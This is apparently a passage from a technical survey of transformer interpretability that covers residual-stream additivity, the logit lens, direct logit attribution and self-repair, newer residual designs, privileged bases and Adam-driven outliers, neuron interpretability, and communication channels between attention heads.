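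Because of this factor, one component's output can change how strongly later blocks read another's. Suppose component A writes $(4, 4, -4, -4)$ and component B writes $(3, -3, 3, -3)$. Both vectors have a mean of 0. A's vector has a standard deviation of 4, and the sum, $(7, 1, -1, -7)$, has a standard deviation of 5. A block that reads the stream before B writes divides A's vector by 4, and a block that reads it afterwards divides it by 5. B's output therefore shrinks A's contribution by a fifth, even though the two vectors are perpendicular.

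In any single read of the residual stream, all components share the same scale, so their relative sizes stay the same. But the scale differs between blocks, tokens and inputs. Elhage and colleagues warn that this makes it hard to compare paths through different sets of layers.

### The logit lens

The logit lens, introduced by nostalgebraist in 2020, applies the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix to the stream at a middle layer. Its output is exactly what the model would predict if every later block wrote zero, which is a conditional identity. Treating that output as what the model "believes" at that layer is an empirical interpretation. Hewitt points out that the architecture would justify this interpretation only if the last layer were a linear function of the middle ones.

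*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) applied the lens to six Pythia models completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and measured how much each layer favoured the correct name, Mary, over John. In the four smaller models, this preference rose above its final value in the middle layers and then fell. In the two largest, with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters, it peaked at the output. A middle-layer reading of the smaller models can therefore overstate their final preference for Mary.

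In many models, layers also remove part of what the previous layer wrote. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) compared the vectors that successive layers add to the stream over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, the vectors from adjacent layers had an average cosine of about -0.2. If two such vectors are equally long, the second cancels about a fifth of the first. A lens reading taken between the two layers includes material that the second layer will remove.

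This pattern is learned during training. Patrawala and colleagues found no consistent sign of it in OLMo 7B after 5 per cent of training, but it had begun to appear by 21 per cent. GPT-2 and the Phi models did not have it at all, although their residual streams are also sums.

### Direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution divides a logit among the components that wrote to the final stream. Let $c_i$ be the output of component $i$, $w_t$ the unembedding weights for token $t$ with the fixed parts of the normalisation folded in, and $\sigma$ the final scale recorded on this input. Then

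$$\text{logit}_t = \sum_i \frac{w_t \cdot c_i}{\sigma} + \text{constant}.$$

Each term is the direct effect of one component. If A and B from the earlier example are the only components and $w_t = (1, 0, 0, -1)$, A's direct effect is $8/5 = 1.6$ and B's is $6/5 = 1.2$, which add up to the logit of 2.8 (with the constant set to 0). The sum is exact for any weights, as long as the scale is the one the model computed on that input.

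The division also depends on the choice of reference point. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a component's effect on a single logit means little by itself. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) shifts the logits so their average is 0. Gupta and colleagues use the difference between the logits of the two names.

A component's direct effect is often a poor measure of how much it matters. A previous-token head may have almost no direct effect on the output even though an induction head cannot work without it. A large direct effect can also be misleading. Deleting B from the example lowers the final scale from 5 to 4, so the logit becomes $8/4 = 2$. The logit drops by only 0.8, although B's direct effect was 1.2, because the smaller scale increases the contribution of A's unchanged vector.

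### Self-repair

Researchers call this shortfall self-repair because the rest of the model makes up for part of the loss when they remove a component. Rushing and Nanda measured it for individual attention heads in several model families, including Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama, on ordinary training text. They replaced a head's output with its output on unrelated text (resample ablation), then subtracted the change in the head's direct effect from the total change in the correct next token's logit. In the example above, self-repair is $-0.8 - (-1.2) = 0.4$.

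For each head, the analysis focused on the 2 per cent of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens the repair exceeded the head's original direct effect, so the model did better without the head.

To separate out the role of normalisation, suppose that no other component changes its output. If $S$ is the final scale before the ablation and $S'$ the scale after it, the logit changes by

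$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE},$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect, measured with the original scale. In the example, this gives $0.25 \times 2.8 - 1.25 \times 1.2 = -0.8$, as before. The first term multiplies the whole logit, so a small change in scale can hide much of a head's effect. With a logit of 15 and a direct effect of 0.5, a ratio of only 1.02 hides more than half of it.

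Heads in the last layer of Pythia-160M provide a clean test. The model runs attention and the MLP in parallel, so only the final normalisation and the unembedding come after these heads. Rushing and Nanda still found self-repair for them.

Across many layers and models, the normalisation scale made up for around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average. Rushing and Nanda divided the repair due to normalisation by the direct effect on each token and capped the result between 0 and 100 per cent, because the raw ratios were often extreme. They advise treating the average as a sign that the mechanism exists rather than a precise measurement. They sometimes describe the 30 per cent as a share of self-repair, which is a different quantity. If a head has a direct effect of 1 and the model makes up for 0.6 of it, including 0.3 through normalisation, then normalisation accounts for 30 per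 cent of the direct effect but half of the self-repair.

Self-repair through normalisation is partly an identity and partly an empirical claim. The formula is a conditional identity, but it doesn't require the scale to shrink. By Pythagoras' theorem, deleting a vector perpendicular to the rest of the stream always shortens the stream. Unrelated vectors in high dimensions are usually nearly perpendicular, so some repair after deletion should occur by default. Replacing the vector with another perpendicular one of equal length would leave the stream's length unchanged. Rushing and Nanda found that for one head in Pythia-160M, the scale shrank on every token they examined when they set the head's output to zero, and on 91 per cent of them when they resampled it. They think this happens because the original output tends to point the same way as the rest of the stream and the replacement does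 not. Only a comparison with randomly initialised networks could show how much of that alignment comes from training.

Rushing and Nanda also found MLP neurons that contribute to self-repair. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Deleting the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3. A few neurons often accounted for much of the repair, but different prompts involved different neurons.

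Ahmad and colleagues argue that such components already oppose the signal in the intact model and weaken in proportion to it, rather than switching on in response to damage. Of the 81 directions in their experiment, 68 had responses that varied reliably with the signal, and 52 of those opposed it. Straight lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the responses at intermediate strengths fairly well. The evidence comes mainly from one true-or-false task, and the team chose directions whose weights favour or suppress words about truth.

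In that experiment, normalisation explained at most 4.5 per cent of the responses that the team checked. As Ahmad and colleagues note, this doesn't contradict the figure of around 30 per cent. They replaced the signal with one from a statement with the opposite truth value instead of deleting it, and a replacement need not shorten the residual stream vector.

Gupta and colleagues did use deletion, setting to zero the outputs of the ten heads in GPT-2 XL that contributed most to the right name. The model recovered 0.97 logits of the resulting drop. Of this, 0.51 came from changes in other heads and MLPs, and 0.32 from heads that normally suppress the predicted name and now did so less, leaving about 0.14, or 14 per cent, for normalisation. The choice of score may explain part of the difference from Rushing and Nanda's result, since the effect of the normalisation scale is proportional to the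 score, and the difference between two names' logits can be much smaller than the logit of the right name.

The amount of repair also varies with model size. Gupta and colleagues found that, for a loss of 0.5 logits, the 410-million-parameter Pythia model made up for slightly more than the full loss, while the 12-billion-parameter model made up for about a quarter. Both models add to the residual stream and normalise it in the same way, so the architecture alone does not determine the amount of repair.

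### Designs that replace the plain sum

Hyper-connections keep several streams, usually four, and mix them at every layer. Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *mHC*, found that the mixing could make training unstable. In a 27-billion-parameter model, the product of the mixing matrices amplified signals up to about 3,000-fold on their worst-case measure. Their version, manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC), requires the entries of each mixing matrix to be nonnegative and each row and column to sum to 1. The DeepSeek-V4 models use this version.

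The constraint preserves a form of additivity. In the notation used earlier, the update is $X_{l+1} = B_l X_l + C_l F_l(A_l X_l)$. Because the columns of $B_l$ add up to 1, mixing does not change the average of the streams, $\bar{x}_l$. Averaging the update gives

$$\bar{x}_{l+1} = \bar{x}_l + \bar{c}_l\, F_l(A_l X_l),$$

where $\bar{c}_l$ is the average of the weights in $C_l$. The average stream is still a running sum of block outputs, but the coefficients now depend on the input. It also isn't enough to determine what the next block computes, since each block reads its own weighted mixture of the streams.

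Virtual weights survive in a weaker form as well. The output of block $i$ enters the input of a later block $k$ with the coefficient

$$s_{ki} = A_k\, B_{k-1} \cdots B_{i+1}\, C_i,$$

which is a single number for each token. The direct connection between two blocks is therefore the usual fixed matrix times a factor that depends on the input. In a standard transformer, all earlier outputs share one such factor, the normalisation scale. With hyper-connections, each earlier block also has its own, so the weights alone no longer show which of two connections is stronger.

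*Attention Residuals* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced the softmax-weighted average of earlier outputs described above. Each layer learns a query vector, whose dot products with the normalised earlier outputs determine the weights. A less resource-intensive version divides the layers into groups, sums the outputs within each group and applies the softmax weights to the group totals. In *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), each group covers four ordinary transformer blocks. Kimi's K3 model, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, also uses Attention Residuals.

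The table compares the designs, using the full version of Attention Residuals.

| Statement | Plain sum | mHC | Attention Residuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A block's input, before normalisation, is a weighted sum of the embedding and earlier outputs | Yes, with every weight equal to 1 | Yes, with weights that depend on the input | Yes, with weights that depend on the input and add up to 1 |
| Subtracting one state from the next gives the block's output | Yes | Only for the average stream, up to a factor | No |
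| A fixed matrix directly connects any two blocks | Yes, up to a shared scale | Yes, up to a factor for each pair | Yes, up to a factor for each pair |
| Head outputs within a layer add up | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Later tokens cannot affect earlier ones | Yes, with a causal mask | Yes, with a causal mask | Yes, with a causal mask |

In the two newer designs, direct logit attribution requires holding the mixing weights fixed as well as the normalisation scale. Attention Residuals may add another passive source of self-repair. If a researcher removes one output from the softmax average, the weights on all the others rise, because the weights must still add up to 1.

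In *Ablate and Rescue*, Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) note that most interpretability methods assume a single stream and don't transfer directly to models with several. They trained a four-stream mHC model with 781 million parameters, froze its mixing matrices at their recorded values, and set pairs of streams to zero. Restoring one stream of a pair undid between 58 and 84 per cent of the change in the model's predictions, depending on the streams. The streams' contributions therefore overlapped a good deal, though not equally, since restoring stream 3 helped more than restoring stream 1. Because the matrices were frozen, these figures exclude any change in mixing that zeroing the streams would have caused.

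Trained models may also mix their streams less than the design allows. If the mixing matrices were exactly the identity, each stream would again be a running sum of block outputs, with its own coefficients. *cmHC* (2026) cites earlier work that found trained mixing matrices often stay close to the identity, so the model behaves much like a set of separate streams. In those models, the near-additivity within each stream is learned.

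## Do the coordinates of the residual stream have no special meaning?

A transformer's equations give no special role to the individual coordinates of the residual stream, which in GPT-2 small are the 768 numbers kept for each token, but some coordinates become special in trained models anyway. Researchers call a basis *privileged* when the architecture or training singles out certain coordinates, so that a single one may carry meaning. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) explain why they expected the stream to have no privileged basis and show that in practice it has one.

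### Rotating the stream

The expectation comes from a symmetry. Take a rotation matrix $R$, which turns vectors without changing their lengths or the angles between them, so that $R^\top R = I$. Apply it to the embedding, the position vectors and everything else that writes to the stream, and apply its inverse to every matrix that reads from the stream:

$$W_{\text{write}} \to R\,W_{\text{write}}, \qquad W_{\text{read}} \to W_{\text{read}}\,R^\top.$$

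The stream now starts at $Rx_0$ instead of $x_0$. When a block receives $Rx$, its reading matrices compute $W R^\top R x = Wx$, so its attention patterns and neuron activations stay the same. The block then writes $R\,F(x)$ to the stream, which becomes $Rx + R\,F(x) = R\,(x + F(x))$. By induction, every later stream vector is the original one rotated. The unembedding matrix also reads from the stream, so the same cancellation leaves the logits unchanged.

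For a two-number stream, let

$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & -0.8 \\ 0.8 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A neuron that reads the stream $(5, 0)$ with weights $(2, 1)$ receives an input of 10. After the rotation, the stream is $(3, 4)$ and the weights are $(0.4, 2.2)$, so the input is still $1.2 + 8.8 = 10$, even though the value that occupied one coordinate now occupies two.

Without normalisation, any invertible matrix could replace $R$, with its inverse on the reading side. Normalisation narrows the choice. RMSNorm divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries, which depends only on the vector's length. If it has a single learned scale for all coordinates, rotating before or after it gives the same result, so rotation symmetry is an architectural identity for these models. RMSNorm usually learns a separate scale for each coordinate, and we have to merge these scales into the next block's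 weights before the symmetry holds.

LayerNorm also subtracts the mean, which depends on the coordinates. It turns $(5, 0)$ into $(1, -1)$ and $(3, 4)$ into $(-1, 1)$, but the rotation that takes $(5, 0)$ to $(3, 4)$ does not take $(1, -1)$ to $(-1, 1)$. Subtracting the mean only removes the component along the direction in which all coordinates are equal, and it treats all perpendicular directions alike. Once we merge the learned scales, GPT-2 small is therefore still symmetric under every rotation that leaves this direction fixed.

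The symmetry means that for any set of weights, there are rotated sets that compute the same function. Training determines which of these sets a model ends up with, so concluding that trained models have no favoured coordinates also requires assuming that training is symmetric.

In a network with full rotation symmetry, rotating the weights rotates the gradient in the same way, so the updates made by plain gradient descent rotate too. If the initial weights come from a normal distribution with equal variance in every direction, all rotated versions of them are equally likely, and so are all rotated versions of the trained weights. "Training favours no coordinates" is therefore an identity for such a network, provided that the optimiser's updates rotate with the weights.

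### Outliers in trained models

Tim Dettmers found that in large transformers, certain coordinates of the stream take values up to 20 times larger than those of any other coordinate. We would not expect this if the coordinates were arbitrary, because a feature of the text represented by a random direction in $d$ dimensions typically adds about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of its length to each coordinate, or 2.8 per cent for a stream with 1,280 dimensions.

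Elhage and colleagues looked for the same outliers in a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 coordinates. They ran 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens through it and counted the coordinates whose absolute value ever exceeded 6. A typical layer had between 20 and 60 of them.

The threshold of 6 is arbitrary, so they also computed the kurtosis of each stream vector, which measures how heavy the tails of a distribution are:

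$$\text{kurtosis}(x) = \frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^4}{\left(\frac{1}{d}\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2\right)^2}.$$

The coordinates of a random direction, or of a sum of random directions, behave like draws from a normal distribution. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3, so that is the value to expect from random directions. A single coordinate of 20 among 1,279 normally distributed ones with a standard deviation of 1 would raise the kurtosis to about 74.

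The trained model's kurtosis was far above 3. When Elhage and colleagues applied a random rotation to the same vectors, it fell almost exactly to 3, so the heavy tails depended on the model's own coordinates. The test can show that a basis is privileged but can't rule it out, because a kurtosis of 3 could also occur in a privileged basis if the features had normally distributed strengths.

### Normalisation and rounding

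LayerNorm was an obvious possible cause of the heavy tails, so Elhage and colleagues trained a model with single-scale RMSNorm instead. The model performed equally well, and the tails of its activations were about as heavy as with LayerNorm, or slightly heavier.

Neel Nanda and Alex Silverstein had suggested another cause. Computers lose precision when they add floating-point numbers of very different sizes, so a model might benefit from keeping large and small features in separate coordinates. To test this, Elhage and colleagues rotated all the weights of the trained RMSNorm model. The loss, initially about 3.02, changed far less than it does between training runs with different random seeds. The rotation symmetry therefore also holds in floating-point arithmetic, at least when running a trained model.

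Rounding could still matter during training, so they trained two more models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the blocks. One used the same rotation for every block, and the other used a different rotation for every read and write. Both reached essentially the same loss as the ordinary model.

| Model | Kurtosis in the stream's coordinates | Kurtosis in the blocks' coordinates |
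|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Far above 3 | Far above 3 (the coordinates are the same) |
| Shared rotation | About 3 | Far above 3 |
| Independent rotations | About 3 | Slightly above 3, mainly in early layers |

In exact arithmetic, the shared-rotation model is the ordinary model written in other coordinates, so only rounding could make the two differ. The outliers stayed in the coordinates in which the blocks store their weights, and rounding in the stream's additions did not move them into the stream's coordinates. The model with independent rotations has no shared coordinates of this kind, and its outliers nearly disappeared, so most of the effect requires many layers that use the same coordinates.

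### The optimiser

Elhage and colleagues tentatively attributed the special role of the residual stream's coordinates to Adam, the optimiser used to train most language models, because it was the strongest remaining candidate among the operations that depend on the choice of coordinates. Adam keeps a running average of each entry of the gradient and another of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. On the first step, the result is roughly the sign of each entry. A gradient of $(5, 0)$ gives a step along $(1, 0)$. Rotating the gradient to $(3, 4)$ gives a step along $(1, 1)$, whereas rotating the original step would give $(0.6, 0.8)$. Adam therefore breaks the condition under which training would favour no coordinates. Elhage and colleagues added that a mechanism they had not identified may also contribute.

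Later experiments changed the optimiser directly. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) introduced OrthoAdam, which leaves the architecture unchanged but rotates the gradients before computing Adam's running averages, so the averages no longer line up with the model's coordinates. Kurtosis dropped sharply, and the outliers effectively vanished. The drop in kurtosis is good evidence that Adam determines which coordinates the outliers occupy. Alone, it would be weak evidence that the outliers had gone, because the shared-rotation model also had low kurtosis in its stream but still had heavy tails along rotated directions.

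*Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) compared two common optimisers, AdamW and AdaFactor, with versions that first rotate the weights into coordinates derived from the gradients. The rotated versions produced weaker outliers and learned more per step. Increasing $\epsilon$, a constant that Adam adds to the divisor, also shrank outliers in transformers with 130 million parameters. A larger $\epsilon$ makes the division matter less, which brings Adam closer to plain gradient descent.

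Comparing Adam with plain gradient descent is harder because gradient descent trains transformers slowly, and a model might have fewer outliers just because it has learned less. The same paper therefore used an MLP image classifier, on which both methods converge at similar speeds, and gradient descent still produced weaker outliers. For transformers, *S2D* (2026) cites earlier work in which Adam pushed the kurtosis more than 100 above the normal value, while it stayed much lower in models trained with gradient descent.

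The coordinates do seem to help Adam, though. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) found that transformers trained worse when Adam worked in randomly rotated coordinates within each layer, and that the matrices producing attention values were the most sensitive. ResNet-50, an image network, was barely affected. Elhage and colleagues did not see training get worse, but they rotated only the side of each matrix that connects to the residual stream. Rotating all the weights in a layer also mixes weights from different neurons or heads.

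These results indicate that Adam is mainly responsible for the outliers, and they show that a transformer can work without them. *S2D* calls their extreme size an artefact of optimisation, and a large value does not make a coordinate meaningful. Deleting the outliers from a trained model could still do harm, since later layers may have learned to use them.

### Neurons are different

The rotation argument fails for MLP neurons, because the network applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately. If two neurons receive $(0, 5)$, ReLU leaves these values unchanged. If we first rotate them with the matrix above, they become $(-4, 3)$, ReLU turns this into $(0, 3)$, and undoing the rotation gives $(2.4, 1.8)$ instead of $(0, 5)$. We can always reorder a network's neurons without changing the function it computes, but we generally cannot rotate them. The architecture therefore makes the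 neurons a privileged basis, whether or not the network has been trained.

That makes neurons good candidates for meaning, but a random network's neurons have learned nothing. In a trained network, the meaningful directions might still cut across the neurons. For example, one concept could be the direction $(0.6, 0.8)$ in the activations of two neurons, and another the direction $(-0.8, 0.6)$. These directions are perpendicular, so the concepts do not interfere with each other, but each changes both neurons' activations. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives this as one way for neurons to be polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation for polysemanticity is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons.

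For several years, most researchers thought that neurons were poor units of analysis. Anthropic (2023) wrote that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding", citing a neuron in the image network InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many teams began using sparse autoencoders, separate networks that re-express a model's activations as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time.

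Earlier work had already suggested that the answer depends on the model's design. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* reports that a new activation function raised the share of neurons with a quickly recognisable meaning from 35 to 60 per cent, although it may have made other features harder to find. Both versions of the model had a privileged basis.

### The case for neurons in 2026

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) reported that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features, and used neurons to trace circuits through language models.

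In October, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, drew wide attention with the claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that a network's neurons and circuits are already its readable parts, which he calls a working hypothesis. The main figures come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. A neuron's activation in this model can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and Cammarata treats the two signs, or poles, separately. Roughly 90 per cent of poles had one main job, about 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. By contrast, a 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

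Cammarata attributes most apparent mixing to neurons that start with one pattern and expand to related ones during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think it responds to an arbitrary mixture of inputs.

Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were interpretable, compared with 99 to 100 per cent in the new one. Since both networks apply their nonlinear functions neuron by neuron, the privileged basis cannot explain the difference.

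The 90 per cent figure depends heavily on what counts as one meaning. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and a stricter judge could count these as separate meanings. Cammarata acknowledges this and advises readers to treat the number as a rough guide.

Other researchers were more doubtful. *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, who works at the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of a leading model's workings. Hilton's estimate and Cammarata's could both be right, because knowing what each neuron responds to is a small part of knowing how billions of weights combine the neurons' outputs. Cammarata accepts that it is still unclear how much combinations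 of neurons matter.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs called experts. When they set the weakest 92.2 per cent of expert neuron activations to zero at each step, the model's loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. AI agents then wrote short descriptions of individual neurons. Given a description, a judge model could tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, since a vague description would often be enough.

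A harder test was to predict a neuron's activation on each token where it fires strongly. Replacing the real values with the predicted ones undid 73 per cent of the damage from removing the neuron that could be undone. Tigges and colleagues conclude that a neuron's important activations serve a small number of functions, but accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9 per cent. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share kept fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. The number kept still rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 per token, because the largest model has 36 times as many neurons. In the model that Tigges and colleagues tested, every token also passes through one shared expert, which they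 left intact. Counting its neurons raises the share kept under their rule from about 8 to about 18 per cent.

These counts limit how simple a neuron-by-neuron explanation of a large model can be. They are consistent with the claim that most neurons have one function, which the same team plans to test in a separate labelling study. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that it is also unknown whether Goodfire's methods work on the leading laboratories' closed models.

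### What neurons write

Most earlier work judged a neuron by the inputs that activate it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for both a password-cracking tool and the writer of the fourth Gospel. These inputs are unrelated, but the neuron promotes the token "John" in both cases (the tool is called John the Ripper). An automated description of the neuron's inputs did not mention the name. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

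Part of this tidiness comes from the architecture. With any weights, an MLP neuron adds its activation times a fixed vector to the residual stream, so it writes along the same line for every input. The empirical finding is that this vector usually has a readable meaning and seldom combines unrelated meanings.

That finding depends on the tool used to read the vectors. Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens, a linear map for each layer, computed by averaging the model's derivatives over many token positions. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that noisy gradients at some positions can corrupt this average, and they describe an improved version.

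The result is also compatible with reports that neurons are polysemantic, because the "John" neuron is polysemantic in the inputs that activate it but has a single meaning in its output. *NeuronScope* (2026), which uses several AI agents to explain neurons, starts from the observation that many neurons activate on several distinct patterns. Shone and Dunlap also say that a single neuron often fires on unrelated inputs.

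Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. The rotation symmetry makes this possible but does not guarantee it. A vector written by an early layer is still in the stream when later layers read it, so the same rotation must apply to every layer. All layers therefore share a set of coordinates, but later layers could still use the same direction to represent something else.

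Facts were more spread out. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, although most of these represented concepts related to the fact.

If neurons carry meaning, they should also be useful without further training. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what activates them and what they write to the residual stream, then used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding the neurons' output vectors to the stream steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

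## Do attention heads and neurons communicate through separate subspaces?

Attention heads and neurons mostly do not communicate through separate subspaces. A transformer has far more of them than its residual stream can keep separate, and their subspaces overlap to varying degrees in trained models. Researchers have found some signals that travel along only one or two dimensions, but several components usually use those dimensions.

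The idea of separate subspaces comes from the remark by Elhage and colleagues, quoted earlier, that heads can easily write to disjoint subspaces. They claim only that this is possible. Testing whether trained heads do it requires knowing how much separation the residual stream has room for and how much random weights already provide.

### How much separation there is room for

The stream of GPT-2 small has room for only 12 perpendicular head subspaces, so the heads of a single layer could fill it. The other 132 heads, the MLPs and the embeddings would then have to share dimensions with them. Neurons are even more crowded. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier layers contain 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

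"Disjoint" can also mean, more weakly, that two subspaces share only the zero vector. Any two of the 144 heads could be disjoint in this sense, and heads with random weights almost certainly are. But such heads can still interact. In two dimensions, the lines along $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$ meet only at zero, yet a component that reads along $(1, 1)$ picks up a signal written along $(1, 0)$, because their dot product is 1. For a later head to receive no signal from an earlier one, its reading directions must be perpendicular to the earlier head's writing directions.

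We can also calculate the least overlap that the heads' outputs must have. Let $P_i$ be the matrix that projects a vector onto the subspace head $i$ writes to. The overlap between two heads, on the scale from 0 to 64 used earlier, is the trace of $P_i P_j$. Add up all 144 projections to get a matrix $S$. Its 768 eigenvalues sum to $144 \times 64 = 9{,}216$, and the sum of their squares is smallest when each equals 12. Therefore

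$$\sum_{i \neq j} \mathrm{tr}(P_i P_j) = \mathrm{tr}(S^2) - 9{,}216 \;\geq\; 768 \times 12^2 - 9{,}216 = 101{,}376.$$

The sum has $144 \times 143$ terms, so the average overlap is at least 4.92. The random level given earlier is 5.33, a twelfth of the maximum of 64. Training therefore cannot reduce the average overlap between heads' outputs to more than about 8 per cent below the random level. This is a conditional identity because it assumes that every head uses its full 64 dimensions.

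The limit applies to keeping outputs separate, and preventing interaction requires far fewer dimensions. If every head wrote to the same 64 dimensions and read only from the other 704, no head would directly affect another, even though all their outputs would be mixed together. So evidence that heads rarely interact is not evidence that they write to separate subspaces.

### The composition score

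To measure how strongly the weights connect two components, Elhage and colleagues introduced the composition score. Write $W$ for the matrix with which the earlier component writes to the stream and $R$ for the matrix with which the later one reads from it. The score is

$$C = \frac{\lVert RW \rVert}{\lVert R \rVert \, \lVert W \rVert},$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert$ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. For an earlier head, $W$ is the OV circuit. For a later head, $R$ is the QK circuit when the signal enters through the keys, the transpose of the QK circuit when it enters through the queries, and the OV circuit when it enters through the values. For two neurons, $R$ and $W$ are single vectors, and $C$ is the size of the cosine between them. The two neurons in the virtual-weight example, which write $(1, 2)$ and read with $(3, -1)$, have a score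 of $1/(\sqrt{5}\sqrt{10})$, or 0.14.

A singular value decomposition makes the score easier to interpret. It splits a matrix into components, each with one input direction, one output direction and a strength called its singular value. Wang shows that

$$C^2 = \sum_{k,l} p_k\, q_l \cos^2\theta_{kl}.$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of the reader's total squared strength in its $k$-th input direction, $q_l$ is the corresponding share for the writer's $l$-th output direction, and $\theta_{kl}$ is the angle between those directions. So the squared score is a weighted average of squared cosines.

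The chance level follows from this formula. Pick a random direction in $d$ dimensions. Its squared cosines with $d$ perpendicular axes add up to 1, and no axis is special, so each one averages $1/d$. If we rotate one component at random, every squared cosine in the formula therefore averages $1/d$. The weights $p_k q_l$ add up to 1, so

$$\mathbb{E}[C^2] = \frac{1}{d},$$

whatever the singular values are. In GPT-2 small this is 1/768, which corresponds to a score of about 0.036.

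The score also depends on how many directions each component uses. The table gives $C^2$ for two heads that each have 64 equally strong directions.

| How the reading and writing directions relate | $C^2$ | Relative to chance |
|---|---|---|
| All perpendicular | 0 | 0 |
| One shared direction, all others perpendicular | 1/4,096 | 0.19 |
| Random | 1/768 | 1 |
| Same 64-dimensional subspace | 1/64 | 12 |

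Two heads connected by a perfect one-dimensional channel can therefore score well below chance. Only components that each use a single direction can reach a score of 1.

Yamagiwa and colleagues object that the composition score gives too much weight to directions with large singular values. They instead measure the overlap between subspaces, ignoring the size of the singular values. Across all pairs of heads in GPT-2 small, the two measures had rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.89. But among pairs in the top 3 per cent on either measure, the correlations were only between -0.25 and 0.19, so the choice of measure largely determines which pairs look most connected.

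The overlap measure identified known connections better. In a two-layer attention-only model, it was large for both pairs that link a previous-token head to the main induction head, whereas the composition score was large for only one. There is still good reason to take strength into account because, as Wang points out, a direction in a head's keys has no effect on attention if the queries never match it. The QK circuit gives such a direction almost no strength, so it barely affects the composition score, but it counts fully towards the overlap between subspaces.

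### Channels of one or two dimensions

*Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) looked for communication channels in the GPT-2 small circuit that picks the right name in a sentence about two people. In this circuit, inhibition heads reduce a later head's attention to the repeated name. That head, L9H9, then copies the other name.

Composition scores for whole heads were too noisy to find these connections, because pairs known to interact did not reliably score higher than random pairs. Merullo and colleagues therefore split each head into its 64 singular components and scored each component separately. One component of the inhibition head L8H6 scored five standard deviations above that head's average for its connection to L9H9. Two components of L3H0, a head that detects repeated tokens, also stood out for their connection to an inhibition head.

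These channels work through the later head's queries and values, respectively. The third connection examined, from a previous-token head to an induction head, works through the keys and had no such outlier. This connection is one of the best established in the field, so low-dimensional channels can't be the only way heads communicate.

The team then edited the weights to test whether the model uses the components. They measured L9H9's attention to the right name minus its attention to the wrong one. Removing the best-connected component from a single inhibition head usually reduced this difference by 7 to 14 per cent, although the effect was weak for L7H3. When they kept only the best-connected component of each inhibition head, the difference fell from about 0.7 to 0.3. When they kept only each head's strongest component, it fell to 0.04. The signal therefore travels along a different direction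 from the one in which these heads write most strongly, which helps explain why it did not show up in the scores for whole heads.

By scaling one component of L8H10, Merullo and colleagues could make L9H9 avoid either the first or the second name in the sentence. This worked whatever the names were, so the direction does not represent a particular name. Scaling components of randomly chosen heads did not have this effect.

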